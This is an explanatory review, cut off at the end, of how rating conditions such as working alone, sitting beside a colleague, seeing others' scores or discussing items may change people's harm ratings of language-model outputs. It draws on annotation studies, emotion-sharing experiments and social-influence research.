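# How Rating Conditions Affect Human Judgments of Harmful Model Outputs

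## What a harm rating records and which conditions can change it

A harm rating is a person's judgment of how dangerous, offensive or disturbing a piece of content is, given as a number, a label or a choice between items. Companies and research groups that build language models pay people to rate the models' outputs. They use the ratings to train and test the models and to check the automatic graders that now do much of the rating. Researchers call the people who rate outputs raters, annotators or labellers interchangeably.

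Much of the research on why ratings differ has looked at who the labellers are. Research on rating conditions, which are everything about the work except the item and the labeller's lasting traits, is more scattered. These conditions include whether labellers work alone or beside someone, whether they can see others' answers, whether they have discussed the item, and how long they have been rating. Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether people rate model outputs differently alone and in company, so the evidence comes mostly from emotion experiments, mock juries, content moderation and annotation research.

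### Formats for rating harm

Labellers pick a number on a severity scale, but the scales differ between studies. In *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), four computer science undergraduates scored the harm in model responses from 0 to 3. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) also uses four levels (safe, low, medium, high), merged from the eight levels of a Microsoft content-safety scale. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used five points, from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", for its DIVE dataset of AI-generated images. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), the scale runs the other way, from 0 for completely unsafe to 5 for completely safe. Anyone comparing results across such studies first has to convert the scores to a common range and direction.

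A policy label is a yes-or-no judgment of whether an output breaks a written rule. Developers train labellers on the rules beforehand. Rastogi and colleagues took their images from an older collection in which five such labellers had marked each image, together with the prompt that produced it, as safe or unsafe. In principle, mood should affect these labels less than it affects answers to an open question about harm, though labellers still have to decide whether a rule covers the case.

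In a pairwise comparison, the labeller sees two outputs and picks the better or the worse one. Labellers can also compare larger sets. For *Ruddit* (2021), a dataset of Reddit comments, they picked the most and the least offensive comment in each set. A comment's score is the share of times it was chosen as most offensive minus the share of times it was chosen as least offensive. If a comment appears in eight sets and labellers pick it as most offensive in four and least offensive in one, it scores 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. A labeller who judges everything slightly more harshly on some days may still put the items in the same order. *MME-Safety* (2026) relied on this when it compared a model's 0–10 harm scores with people's, converting the scores into relative rankings to reduce bias in absolute scoring. However, the order of two items does not show whether both are mild or both are appalling.

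Several labellers usually rate each item, and someone has to merge their answers. Rastogi and colleagues used a majority vote for the policy labels, the most common score for the crowd's ratings and, in simulations of ordinary safety testing, the average of five scores compared with a cut-off. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) merged each labeller's own answers about each chatbot conversation into one verdict. Labellers answered safe, unsafe or unsure to between 16 and 24 safety questions, and a single "unsafe" made their overall verdict unsafe. A condition that changes one answer can therefore change the verdict. For one conversation, 61 of 104 labellers had a verdict of unsafe, 35 safe and 8 unsure. A majority vote would label it unsafe and discard the other 43 verdicts.

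Reducing a scale to yes or no loses more information. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected harm ratings on a four-point scale and then collapsed them into two classes for training. More than a quarter of the prompts ended up with a different yes/no label from the one in the source dataset.

### Where the ratings go

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare or score a language model's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can learn a habit that enough labellers share, though how much of it the model learns depends on the mathematical method used to fit it to their judgments.

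Written rules have since replaced part of this work. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of principles and OpenAI maintains a detailed specification of model behaviour. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety measure for difficult conversations is the share of responses that do not violate the company's policies. People take part in those evaluations as red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour.

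Developers still use human ratings as the standard for checking automated judges, sometimes only a small number of them. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) used a Gemini model to label 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, about 2.5%, and the researchers measured how well the model agreed with each person. If the two people had worked in one room and compared notes, any effect on their labels would also have affected the evidence for trusting the model's other labels.

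Rating conditions can also affect whether an automatic grader appears to match human judgment. *OpenSafeIntent* compared how far its grader's harm scores fell from the human average with how far one labeller typically fell from the average of the other three. The two errors were comparable, so the researchers judged the grader close to human level. The four labellers, all students, filled in spreadsheets independently. If they had seen one another's scores and converged, the human error would have shrunk and the same grader might have failed the check.

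Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found that current language models cannot reliably replace labellers from different cultures, although fine-tuned models could identify the items on which such labellers disagree. If developers use models to find these contested items and people to rate them, people will spend more of their time on the items where rating conditions probably have the most effect.

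### Distress, judgment and scale use

A harm score can mix how bad the item made the labeller feel, how harmful the labeller thinks it is, and how the labeller turns that opinion into a number. The feeling and the opinion can easily differ. For example, a labeller may feel disgusted by a good horror story but consider it harmless, and may be bored by instructions for disabling a chemical plant's safety valves while recognizing that they could kill people.

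Some developers have asked about distress separately. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) asked its toxicity labellers about their well-being roughly every two and three-quarter hours. Counting each person's most negative answer, 30.2% found that the work hurt their well-being "much more" than similar tasks without toxic text, and another 32.1% "a bit more". These figures include anyone who felt this way at some point, so they are higher than the share who felt it at a typical point. In two pilots for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), with 20 and 100 labellers, people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful language. Seven reported less impact than from similar tasks, seven reported about the same, and all the others believed they had seen no harmful language. Distress evidently depends on the task, and a harm score alone does not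 show how distressed the labeller was.

The wording of the question also matters. Rastogi and colleagues asked "How harmful do you find this?" and, separately, "How harmful would others find this?" Scores on the personal question were lower on average, with many more answers of "not at all harmful". Differences between groups of labellers were also wider on that question. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, compared with 0.52 on the question about others. Neither question measures distress, but labellers are more likely to consult their own reactions when answering the personal one. A condition that affects feelings could therefore plausibly change that answer without changing the answer about others, and a form with only one harm question would not show the difference.

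Scale use is harder to see, and Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, give the clearest account of it. They write $V_i$ for the true severity of item $i$, which nobody can observe, and $V_i^j = f_j(V_i)$ for its severity as labeller $j$ perceives it. A second function gives the probability that the labeller's score $S_{ij}$ reaches $k$ or more:

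$$P(S_{ij} \ge k \mid V_i^j) = M_{jk}(V_i^j)$$

Here $f_j$ represents the harm judgment and $M_{jk}$ represents the use of the scale. Two labellers can perceive an item identically and still rate it 2 and 4 because they use the scale differently.

To study this in real data, Mishra and colleagues needed something to hold the scores against. They used yes/no labels, either from trained labellers or from the rest of the crowd. For each score $s$ they computed the share of items with that score that the reference marks unsafe, which they call $Precision(s)$. If higher scores mean more severe items, the share should climb with $s$. Their first measure, monotonic precision area, adds up

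$$Y(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1} \left\{ Precision(s) - \max_{0 \le j \le i} Precision(j) \right\}$$

over all scores and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a 0–4 scale. Suppose that for one labeller the shares at scores 0 to 4 are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The total is 4.0 and the measure 0.67. For another labeller they are 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives 3.2 and 0.53. The second labeller's 3 carries no more information about severity than her 1.

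Their other measure, weighted recall area, amounts to the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn safe one. A labeller can do well on this measure and poorly on the first by separating unsafe items from safe ones but scoring items in the middle of the scale inconsistently.

Some groups in the DIVE data showed roughly this pattern. Measured against the trained labellers' verdicts, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, but they separated unsafe from safe images about as well as the other groups. Among East Asian labellers as a whole, the share of images that the trained labellers had marked unsafe did not rise steadily as scores increased from 1 to 3. A score of 3 therefore does not indicate the same amount of harm in every group's ratings.

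How much of this reflects scale use itself is less certain. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the trained labellers' verdicts with those of the remaining crowd, Black labellers' groups came last on both measures, which they had not done before. Some of what looks like unusual scale use must therefore be disagreement with the reference about what is harmful, and the data cannot fully separate $f_j$ from $M_{jk}$. The images are also unusual, since Rastogi and colleagues favoured those that had most divided earlier labellers. The distinction still matters for rating conditions, because an average score can rise with others present when $M_{jk}$ changes, even if nobody thinks the item is more harmful than before.

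Psychometrics offers a partial correction. The researchers behind *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) estimated a score for each comment and a strictness for each labeller from the same ratings, with a reported reliability of 94% for both. *Rating the Raters* (2026) sets out the terms of this kind of model. In its standard form, the log-odds that labeller $j$ gives comment $n$ response $k$ instead of $k-1$ on survey question $i$ are

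$$\ln \frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_n$ is the comment's hate speech score, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the question, $\alpha_j$ the labeller's "severity" and $\tau_k$ the threshold for the response. Severity has an unexpected sense here: a labeller with a high $\alpha_j$ needs more before calling a comment hateful. One extra unit of it divides the odds of the next step up the scale by about 2.7.

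The correction gives each labeller one $\alpha_j$, so if a labeller did all her ratings in a shared room, the estimate combines the room's effect with her own. And because $\alpha_j$ shifts all her ratings in the same direction, it cannot represent a labeller whose high scores rise while her low scores fall.

### Lasting differences and the ladder of company

Some differences between labellers last from one session to the next. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) recruited 828 people to rate the toxicity of posts about eight identity groups. Each post received six ratings, half of them from members of the group in question. The posts are synthetic, so they are closer to model outputs than the posts in most hate speech research. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but they gave posts about Asian people lower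 ratings than members did. A developer deals with such differences by deciding whom to recruit. A rating condition, by contrast, can change for the same person from one day to the next, and the developer usually controls it. If one office works in teams and another does not, a difference in their ratings could come from the people or from the teamwork. Random assignment is important in this field because it helps separate the two.

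*Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested a way of eliciting ratings that was meant to draw on labellers' lived experience. The 60 people in that version gave a mean harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale, against 2.78 from 44 people in the control version (p = .029). The effect varied by content domain, with the mean rising from 2.53 to 3.33 in one and slipping from 2.94 to 2.88 in another. The content of the items was the same in both versions, though the samples are too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect's exact size.

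The social conditions form a ladder, on which each step gives labellers more contact with other people's judgments.

| Condition | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The labeller scores with nobody present and no sight of other answers | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Silent company | Another person is present or viewing the same item, and nobody exchanges scores or opinions | Awareness of someone else |
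| Visible scores | Labellers see what others gave before scoring, without discussion | Other people's opinions, as numbers |
| Deliberation | Labellers discuss the item, then score it | Reasons, tone of voice, the chance to persuade |
| Joint verdict | The group has to return one rating | The need to agree |

A condition on the ladder does not always include the ones below it. For example, a labeller working alone at home can see scores that other people entered hours earlier. The ladder is useful for interpreting experiments. If people who rated alone and people who returned a joint verdict gave different ratings, the cause could be the presence of others, information about their scores, discussion or the pressure to agree, and the comparison cannot show which.

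Real projects often fall somewhere between having annotators work entirely alone and having them discuss each item. The annotators of *HarmPot* (2024), who rated how likely social media posts were to lead to offline harm, attended a compulsory weekly "venting out" meeting to talk about what they had read. The organisers took care not to push for agreement and published each annotator's labels separately. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) surveyed its annotators at the end about how much interacting with one another had helped them interpret the task. These conversations take place outside the rating of individual items, but they may well affect later scores, and a dataset described as "independently annotated" could have involved plenty of unreported discussion.

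### Mean shift and extremity

Conditions can change a set of scores in two ways that are easy to mix up. A mean shift is a change in the average score, up or down. Extremity is the average distance of the scores from the midpoint of the scale, whichever side they fall on. For $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and midpoint $m$,

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - m|$$

If four labellers working alone give scores of 6, 6, 2 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 8, the mean is 4 and the extremity, or average distance from the midpoint of 4, is 2. If the same labellers give 7, 7, 1 and 1 with others present, the mean is still 4 but the extremity rises to 3. A study that reports only means would show no effect, even though every labeller's score changed.

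Converting ratings to yes/no labels can hide it too. With a cutoff at the midpoint, both sets have two harmful and two harmless ratings, but with a cutoff at 7, the first set has no harmful ratings and the second has two. Suvarna and colleagues, for instance, counted scores above 3 on their 1–5 scale as toxic, so a labeller's move from 4 to 5 would not change the final labels.

The choice of items can also hide whether company made the labellers harsher or merely more emphatic. If all the items are bad and every score goes from 6 to 7, mean and extremity both rise by 1, which fits either explanation. Mild items separate the two, because harsher labellers would raise a score of 2 towards 3, while more emphatic ones would lower it towards 1. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, only 3.66% of the pairs counted as harmful. In a mostly harmless corpus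 like that one, more emphatic labellers would probably lower the average harm score.

Extremity is also different from disagreement. Four scores of 7 are more extreme than four scores of 6, but the labellers agree perfectly in both cases, so agreement statistics can't measure extremity. It has to be calculated from individual scores, because scores of 7, 7, 1 and 1 average to 4, the midpoint. The midpoint of a harm scale is itself partly a convention, since 0 means harmless and 4 means moderately harmful rather than no opinion. A drop from 2 to 1 moves away from the midpoint, but the labeller may be less worried and no more emphatic.

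## Experiments on viewing unpleasant material in silent company

Psychologists have made two opposing predictions about people who view unpleasant material beside someone else in silence. Under the amplification hypothesis, sharing an experience makes it more intense, so a disturbing picture feels worse in company and a pleasant one feels better. Under the social buffering hypothesis, company reduces the stress of an unpleasant experience. Two people reading the same violent threat side by side for a labelling task would each react more strongly than they would alone if amplification applies, and less strongly if buffering does.

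### How company could change a reaction

Amplification may occur because people who know that someone else is looking at the same thing concentrate on it more, and so notice more of what is good or bad about it. *The world looks better together* (Boothby, Smith and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people also partly simulate a companion's experience, and that this second-hand reaction adds to their own.

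Explanations of buffering start from the idea that a person who feels safe and supported has less reason to stay alert. *Physical Proximity With Social Support Regulates Vigilance to Threat* links startle reactions, one measure of that alertness, to how near a supportive person is. *Unpacking the buffering effect of social support figures* reports that support reduces both psychological and bodily responses to threat, but that researchers do not understand the process well.

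Feeling safe could also make reactions stronger. Boothby and colleagues argue that people who feel safe beside someone close stop watching for threats and managing the impression they make, so they pay more attention to the item and react to it more intensely. A trusted colleague could therefore make a labeller calmer in general but more sensitive to the text she is rating.

Company could also make everything slightly more pleasant, whether the item is good or bad. Suppose that someone alone rates a picture $s$ on a scale from very unpleasant to very pleasant, with midpoint $m$, and in company rates it $s'$. One equation can hold both effects:

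$$s' = m + (1+a)(s-m) + b$$

Amplification means $a > 0$, and a general lift means $b > 0$. On a scale from 0 to 12, an $a$ of 0.1 moves a rating of 2 down to 1.6 and a rating of 10 up to 10.4. A $b$ of 0.1 moves the same ratings to 2.1 and 10.1. Buffering would raise the 2 and leave the 10 unchanged. An experiment needs both pleasant and unpleasant items to distinguish these three effects, just as a harm-rating study needs both mild and severe items.

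### Chocolate and cold water

The best-known evidence for amplification comes from two small tasting experiments. In *Shared Experiences Are Amplified*, Boothby, Clark and Bargh (2014) sat students with a second participant who secretly worked for the researchers. In the first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Sharing Makes Both Good and Bad Experiences More Intense*, 23 female students each tasted one piece of chocolate while the other woman tasted hers, and one while the other woman looked at a booklet of paintings. The students liked the chocolate more when the other woman was also tasting it, and tended to find it more flavourful, even though both pieces came from the same bar.

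That result could mean that company amplifies an experience, or that it makes any experience more pleasant. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a 90% dark chocolate that people had found unpleasant in earlier tests. Pacific Standard's *To Intensify an Experience, Bring a Friend* reports that the 22 students were again all women and that the researchers had told their associate to stay stoic. In the unshared tasting, the associate looked through booklets of calculators, according to The New Republic's *Shared Experiences Make Them More Enjoyable*. This time the students liked the shared piece less than the unshared one. During the shared tasting, they also felt more absorbed and thought more about what the associate was thinking and feeling.

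A general lift cannot explain why the bitter chocolate tasted worse, so the second experiment is the important one, but it is very small. With 22 people who each taste both pieces, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more. When small studies do detect an effect, their estimates of its size also tend to be too large.

The experiments also make a narrower comparison than the word "shared" suggests. They compare two people attending to the same thing with two people in the same room attending to different things. The second woman sat at the table throughout, so nobody tasted anything alone.

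In a follow-up, *Psychological Distance Moderates the Amplification of Shared Experience*, Boothby, Smith and colleagues (2016) predicted that amplification would occur only between people who feel close. They varied social distance in one experiment and physical distance in the other. People who had spent ten minutes getting to know the other taster liked the chocolate more, and found it more flavourful, than people who had not. Both experiments used pleasant experiences, so they cannot show whether ten minutes' acquaintance would make an unpleasant experience worse.

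*When more is not merrier* (Nahleen, Dornin and Takarangi, 2019), a study from Flinders University, tested this more directly for pain. Participants held a hand in painfully cold water while the researchers' accomplice did either the same thing or a different task. Those who shared the task reported more sensory characteristics of pain and more stress over time. They also thought more about the accomplice's thoughts and feelings, which statistically accounted for some of the effects. Perhaps they imagined the accomplice's pain and added it to their own. Raters would probably find it harder to imagine what a colleague is feeling while silently reading instructions for committing fraud.

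### Pictures and films

Some experiments with pictures and films have also found amplification. *Wanting without enjoying* (Jolly, Tamir and colleagues, 2019) describes work by Shteynberg and colleagues in which people found negative images more negative, frightening videos scarier and sad videos sadder when they attended to them with others. Several later studies have not found this effect for unpleasant material.

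In *Beautiful friendship*, Wagner, Galli and colleagues (2014) recruited 30 pairs of female friends. One friend lay in a brain scanner and the other sat in the next room. Before each picture, each woman read on screen whether her friend would also see it or do a number task instead. In reality, both saw the same pictures in the same order, so only their belief about sharing changed. After each picture, they rated how they felt on a 13-point scale.

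The analysis covered 58 women. For emotional pictures, they rated their feelings 0.112 points more positive when they believed they were sharing (p = .017). For negative pictures alone, the rise was 0.088 (standard error 0.057, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.03 to 0.20). This is weak evidence that sharing helps with unpleasant pictures, and the estimated benefit is less than 1% of the scale's range. For positive pictures, the rise was 0.136 (standard error 0.074). Sharing had no effect on arousal, which the women rated separately.

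Wagner and colleagues chose positive and negative pictures that were, on average, equally far from the midpoint, so the equation above can be applied to their results. The average of the two changes gives an estimate of 0.112 for $b$. Half the difference between them estimates how far amplification pushed ratings outward, which is 0.024 with a standard error of about 0.05. The results therefore fit a small general lift best, though they do not rule out a little amplification too. They also don't look much like pure buffering, because ratings rose at least as much for the pleasant pictures as for the unpleasant ones.

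Jolly and colleagues tried several set-ups and found no effect in any of them. Their clearest test for unpleasant material involved 129 people, who each sat beside a researcher's accomplice and watched a happy video, a bittersweet one and a sad one, in which an elderly man described the Holocaust. In the shared condition, the participant and the accomplice watched the videos in the same order; in the other, the order differed. The sad video affected the two groups almost identically (d = 0.02, 95% CI −0.34 to 0.38). Another experiment, with frightening clips, also found no difference.

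The sad-video result is compatible with an effect of a third of a standard deviation, but not with one as large as 0.95, the average that Boothby and colleagues took from earlier studies when planning their 2017 experiments. Jolly and colleagues call their own experiments conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different materials, and do not regard them as a refutation. They suggest that their set-ups may have been too minimal to produce an effect. They also mention a meta-analysis in which synchrony between people had a small positive effect on mood, but synchrony is a much stronger kind of sharing than watching the same screen in silence.

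Participants still wanted company. In three further experiments, people chose before each clip whether to watch it at the same time as their partner, and each choice carried a small payment. They gave up between 19% and 36% of what they could have earned to watch together, yet did not enjoy the shared clips more. So if labellers ask to work side by side, their manager can't infer much from the request about how it would affect their feelings or scores.

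In a conference poster, *Shared Experiences Make Us Feel Better, Not Worse*, Ogawa, Pinellii and Higgins (2021) found that sharing a positive stimulus strengthened positive feelings, but sharing a negative one did not strengthen negative feelings. Sharing either kind of stimulus made people feel more connected.

In the most recent experiment, *The Influence of Shared Attention and Friendship on Emotional Processing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 22 pairs of friends with 17 pairs of strangers. Partners faced each other with a computer screen blocking their view. Before each image, a cue indicated whether the partner would see the same image or a different one. The cue was sometimes false, so the researchers could separate the belief that an image was shared from whether it actually was. Participants then rated their own pleasure and arousal on nine-point scales.

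Chen and colleagues report that sharing raised pleasure by 0.12 points for negative images, but that figure is relative to the effect for neutral images, where sharing lowered pleasure by 0.10 points. The net rise for negative images therefore appears to be only about 0.02 points. The near-zero effect of sharing across all images (p = .997) is consistent with this estimate. They also describe the rise as stronger between friends, but their final model of pleasure contains no interaction between sharing and friendship.

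Friendship made a clearer difference to arousal. Friends reported 0.27 points less arousal than strangers when viewing neutral images, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 0.43 points wider for negative images (p < .001). This looks like buffering, but it did not depend on whether the friends believed they were seeing the same image. The researchers also could not assign friendship at random, so people who took part with a friend may differ from those who took part with a stranger.

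### Company compared with being alone

Fewer experiments have compared company with real solitude, the choice a developer faces when deciding whether labellers should work at home or in an office. Boothby and colleagues did so in 2017, with 34 people alone and 36 in pairs. Everyone rated 48 moderately likeable photographs of things such as landscapes and sculptures. The people in pairs turned back to back to write their ratings, so neither could see the other's.

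On average, company made no detectable difference to how much people liked the pictures, which they rated 5.65 out of 10 alone and 5.81 in pairs (p = .58). Ratings did differ between pairs who already knew each other and pairs who did not. The researchers followed this up with a second experiment, in which they randomly assigned people to view pictures with someone close, with a stranger or alone. Across the two experiments, people liked the pictures more with someone close than they did alone, and less with a stranger, but averaging over all pairs had hidden these opposite shifts.

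This result is hard to extend to unpleasant material because Boothby and colleagues used only pleasant pictures. People may have liked these less beside a stranger because the stranger dulled their reactions or because the stranger put them in a worse mood. An unpleasant picture should seem milder in the first case and worse in the second.

In *Electroencephalography (EEG) Reveals Increased Frontal Activity in Social Presence* (Soiné, Flöck and Walla, 2021), participants viewed unpleasant, neutral and pleasant pictures, both alone and with someone they were close to standing about an arm's length away. Of 30 participants, 19 produced usable data. Their average arousal at unpleasant pictures was 4.47 on a seven-point scale in both conditions. With company, it rose from 4.27 to 4.52 for neutral pictures and fell from 5.0 to 4.8 for pleasant ones. The brain recordings also differed reliably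 only for neutral pictures, which the researchers attribute to the ambiguity of those pictures.

The sample is small, and a programming error lost the ratings of how pleasant the pictures were. The reported p-values for arousal, .007 and .008, should be about .014 and .016 for 19 people. Skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, was higher with company across the whole session. But the companion could see the participant's face as well as the screen, so being watched could have caused the rise.

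A stranger's presence can apparently reduce fear in some people. In *Social buffering of human fear is shaped by gender, social concern*, Qi, Bruch and colleagues (2021) played unpleasant sounds to people alone and with a stranger of the same gender present. They found that the reduction in fear varied with gender and social concern, a sensitivity to social anxiety.

The evidence on group size is mixed. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, a review, describes experiments by Tedeschi and colleagues in which belonging to a group reduced fear of threatening stimuli, and larger groups reduced it more. *The nature and distribution of affiliative behaviour during exposure to mild threat* reports that, in photographs of haunted-house visitors, the proportion showing fear did not vary with group size (p = .72). These visitors were not in silent company,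 since they knew one another and often gripped each other. Their facial expressions also may not match how frightened they felt.

### Possible explanations for the conflict

The table sets out the main experiments that used unpleasant material.

| Experiment | Companion | Comparison | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boothby, Clark and Bargh | New acquaintance | Same or separate activity | The chocolate | Worse when shared |
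| Nahleen and colleagues | Accomplice | Same or separate activity | Their own pain and stress | Worse when shared |
| Wagner and colleagues | Friend in another room | Same or separate activity | Their own feelings | Slightly better, but uncertain |
| Jolly and colleagues | Accomplice | Same video at the same time or not | Their own feelings | No difference |
| Chen and colleagues | Friend or stranger | Same or different image | Their own feelings | Little change |
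| Soiné and colleagues | Someone close, watching | Company or alone | Their own arousal | No difference |

The relationship between the two people does not explain why these results differ. An accomplice made cold water more stressful but had no effect on reactions to a sad video. If closeness always strengthened amplification, the friends in Wagner and colleagues' study should have felt worse when viewing negative pictures, but if anything they felt slightly better. Friendship may still reduce arousal, as Chen and colleagues found, but arousal is a different outcome from unpleasantness.

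Shared attention does not explain the conflict either, because the first five experiments all compare attending to the same thing with attending to different things, and their results still conflict.

The wording of the question is a more promising explanation. Chen and colleagues propose that sharing makes people's own feelings more positive but their judgment of a negative item more negative, and they cite earlier research in which both happened. The experiments with bitter chocolate and with pictures viewed alongside a friend fit this proposal, because people rated the chocolate in the first and their own feelings in the second. The cold-water experiment does not fit, because people rated their own pain and stress and still reported more of both. To test the idea, researchers would have to ask both questions about the same items in one experiment.

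Chance may also explain some of the conflict. The bitter chocolate result comes from only 22 people, and the larger sad-video experiment found almost no effect. If silent sharing changes reactions to unpleasant pictures and films at all, the average effect is probably small. Tastes and pain could differ, because people feel them in their own bodies and can easily imagine a companion feeling the same.

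### Being observed

A labeller who thinks a colleague can see her screen may also change her answer without feeling any different. In their 2007 review, *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan concluded that survey respondents similarly edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with third parties. For example, people report more illegal drug use when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions. People also tend to admit less when a parent is in the room, while a spouse's presence makes little consistent difference.

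Most sensitive survey questions are about the respondent's own behaviour. A harm rating is about material the labeller didn't produce, but it can still reveal something about the labeller. A colleague might think a labeller callous for giving a racist joke a low score, or squeamish for giving a gory image a high one. Being observed could therefore raise scores on some topics and lower them on others, and the average across all topics might not change.

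Wagner and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people watching a film smiled more and looked sad less often when a friend was watching it too, even in another room. Researchers still dispute whether such expressions reflect feelings or are signals to other people. The same doubt would apply to a harm score that a colleague could see.

### From feelings to harm ratings

Participants in these experiments reported liking, pleasure, arousal, pain or stress, mostly in response to pictures, tastes or cold water. None were asked how harmful a text was. Any effect of silent company on feelings should carry over most to questions about the labeller's own reaction and least to policy labels.

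If Chen and colleagues are right about the wording of the question, company could reduce labellers' distress while raising the harm scores they give. A developer who saw that a shared room improved well-being could not assume that the scores had stayed the same. Similarly, lower stress among networked content moderators would not show whether their judgments of harm had changed.

The effects on feelings in the picture experiments would be tiny as changes in harm ratings. The 0.088-point increase for negative pictures would be about 0.03 points on a severity scale from 0 to 4. By comparison, the new elicitation method in *Activating the Annotator* raised the mean harm rating by 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Amplification might be larger for harm judgments than for feelings, but there is no good estimate of its size.

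Ordinary offices also differ from the shared conditions in these experiments. Labellers usually work through separate queues, so two people at neighbouring desks are looking at different items, as in the unshared conditions. Even if both have the same text, one may finish it before the other has started. To recreate the shared condition, a developer would have to show both labellers the same item at the same moment and tell them so. Colleagues also get to know each other over months, while most of the accomplices in these experiments were people the participants had just met.

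Neutral items may deserve more attention. Soiné and colleagues found that company raised people's arousal when they viewed neutral pictures but not unpleasant ones, and Chen and colleagues found that sharing made neutral images slightly less pleasant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may start thinking about how their partner sees them when an image gives them little to react to. Both effects are small and need replication. If they hold for text, company would affect ratings of borderline outputs more than ratings of appalling ones, and a small change in score is most likely to change the label of a borderline output.

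## Experiments on seeing others' scores and discussing them

A labeller whose form displays earlier scores learns what others think, unlike one who rates beside a silent colleague. She may see that three people gave an item a 6 when she was leaning towards a 4. She might think she missed something, or she might not want to be the odd one out. Either way, her score is likely to move towards theirs, and the team will agree more than if everyone had worked alone. Researchers have tested whether this also makes judgments more accurate, and what happens when people discuss their scores.

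### Estimates that converge

The clearest experiment on visible scores used questions with known answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police registered in 2006. They answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw no information about the others' answers for two questions, the group's average from the previous round for another two, and all 12 individual estimates for the last two. The researchers paid up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each answer close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with the group.

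Students who saw no other estimates barely changed their own. Among students who did see others' estimates, the estimates converged, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. It improved slightly, mainly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to their choice of questions, for which typical guesses were too low and the displayed averages too high, so seeing the average happened to move guesses toward the correct answer. Students who saw others' estimates also became more confident than those who did not.

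An identity shows how agreement can rise without accuracy. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the estimates, $\bar{x}$ their average and $T$ the true value, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - T)^2 = (\bar{x} - T)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average error of the individuals. The right side contains the error of the group's average and the diversity of the estimates. Suppose four people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, see one another's answers, and estimate again.

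| | Estimates | Average | Individual error | Group error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 8, 12, 20 | 11 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| After | 9, 10, 12, 13 | 11 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The individuals have improved a great deal, but only by moving towards an average that was already 11. Visible scores could therefore help a developer who collects one rating per item, but a developer who averages several ratings gains nothing in this example and loses the spread that showed how uncertain the average was. If the four had converged further, to 10.5, 11, 11 and 11.5, they would agree even more closely, but the truth would lie outside their range. Lorenz and colleagues found a milder version of this when students saw others' estimates, with the truth lying closer to the edge of the group's range.

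The students' first estimates, given before they saw anyone else's, also seemed less diverse when they knew that the group would get information about those estimates. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the students may have felt uneasy about publishing an answer far from everyone else's. If so, a labeller who knows that colleagues will see her score could become more cautious even if she can't see theirs.

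Unlike these estimates, harm ratings have no official true value, and Lorenz and colleagues expect people to follow one another more on matters of opinion, though they did not test this. But a severity scale also limits how far apart ratings can be, which leaves less room to converge. A scale from 0 to 4 excludes extreme answers like those that raised the students' average estimate of Switzerland's population density to 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184 and the median estimate was 130.

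### Votes on news sites

Online votes are closer to harm ratings because they express an opinion about a piece of text. Ordinary voting records make it hard to tell whether early votes influence later ones, since a comment with many early up-votes may simply be a good comment. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore assigned the early votes at random on an unnamed news site. Their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers gave 4,049 of them an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote, according to the Brazilian press review Observatório da Imprensa, and left the rest alone.

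The next person to view a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it, and its final rating averaged 25% higher than that of comments given no false vote. False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from readers who apparently wanted to correct them.

A rise in up-votes could mean that readers changed their opinions or that more of the readers who already approved voted. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), one of the researchers explains that they separated the two by following the same users over time. They found little evidence that the false votes had drawn in a different kind of voter, but the share of up-votes had changed within groups of similar users. Paid labellers normally have to score whatever is in their queue, so an effect on opinions could carry over to them but an effect on turnout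 would not.

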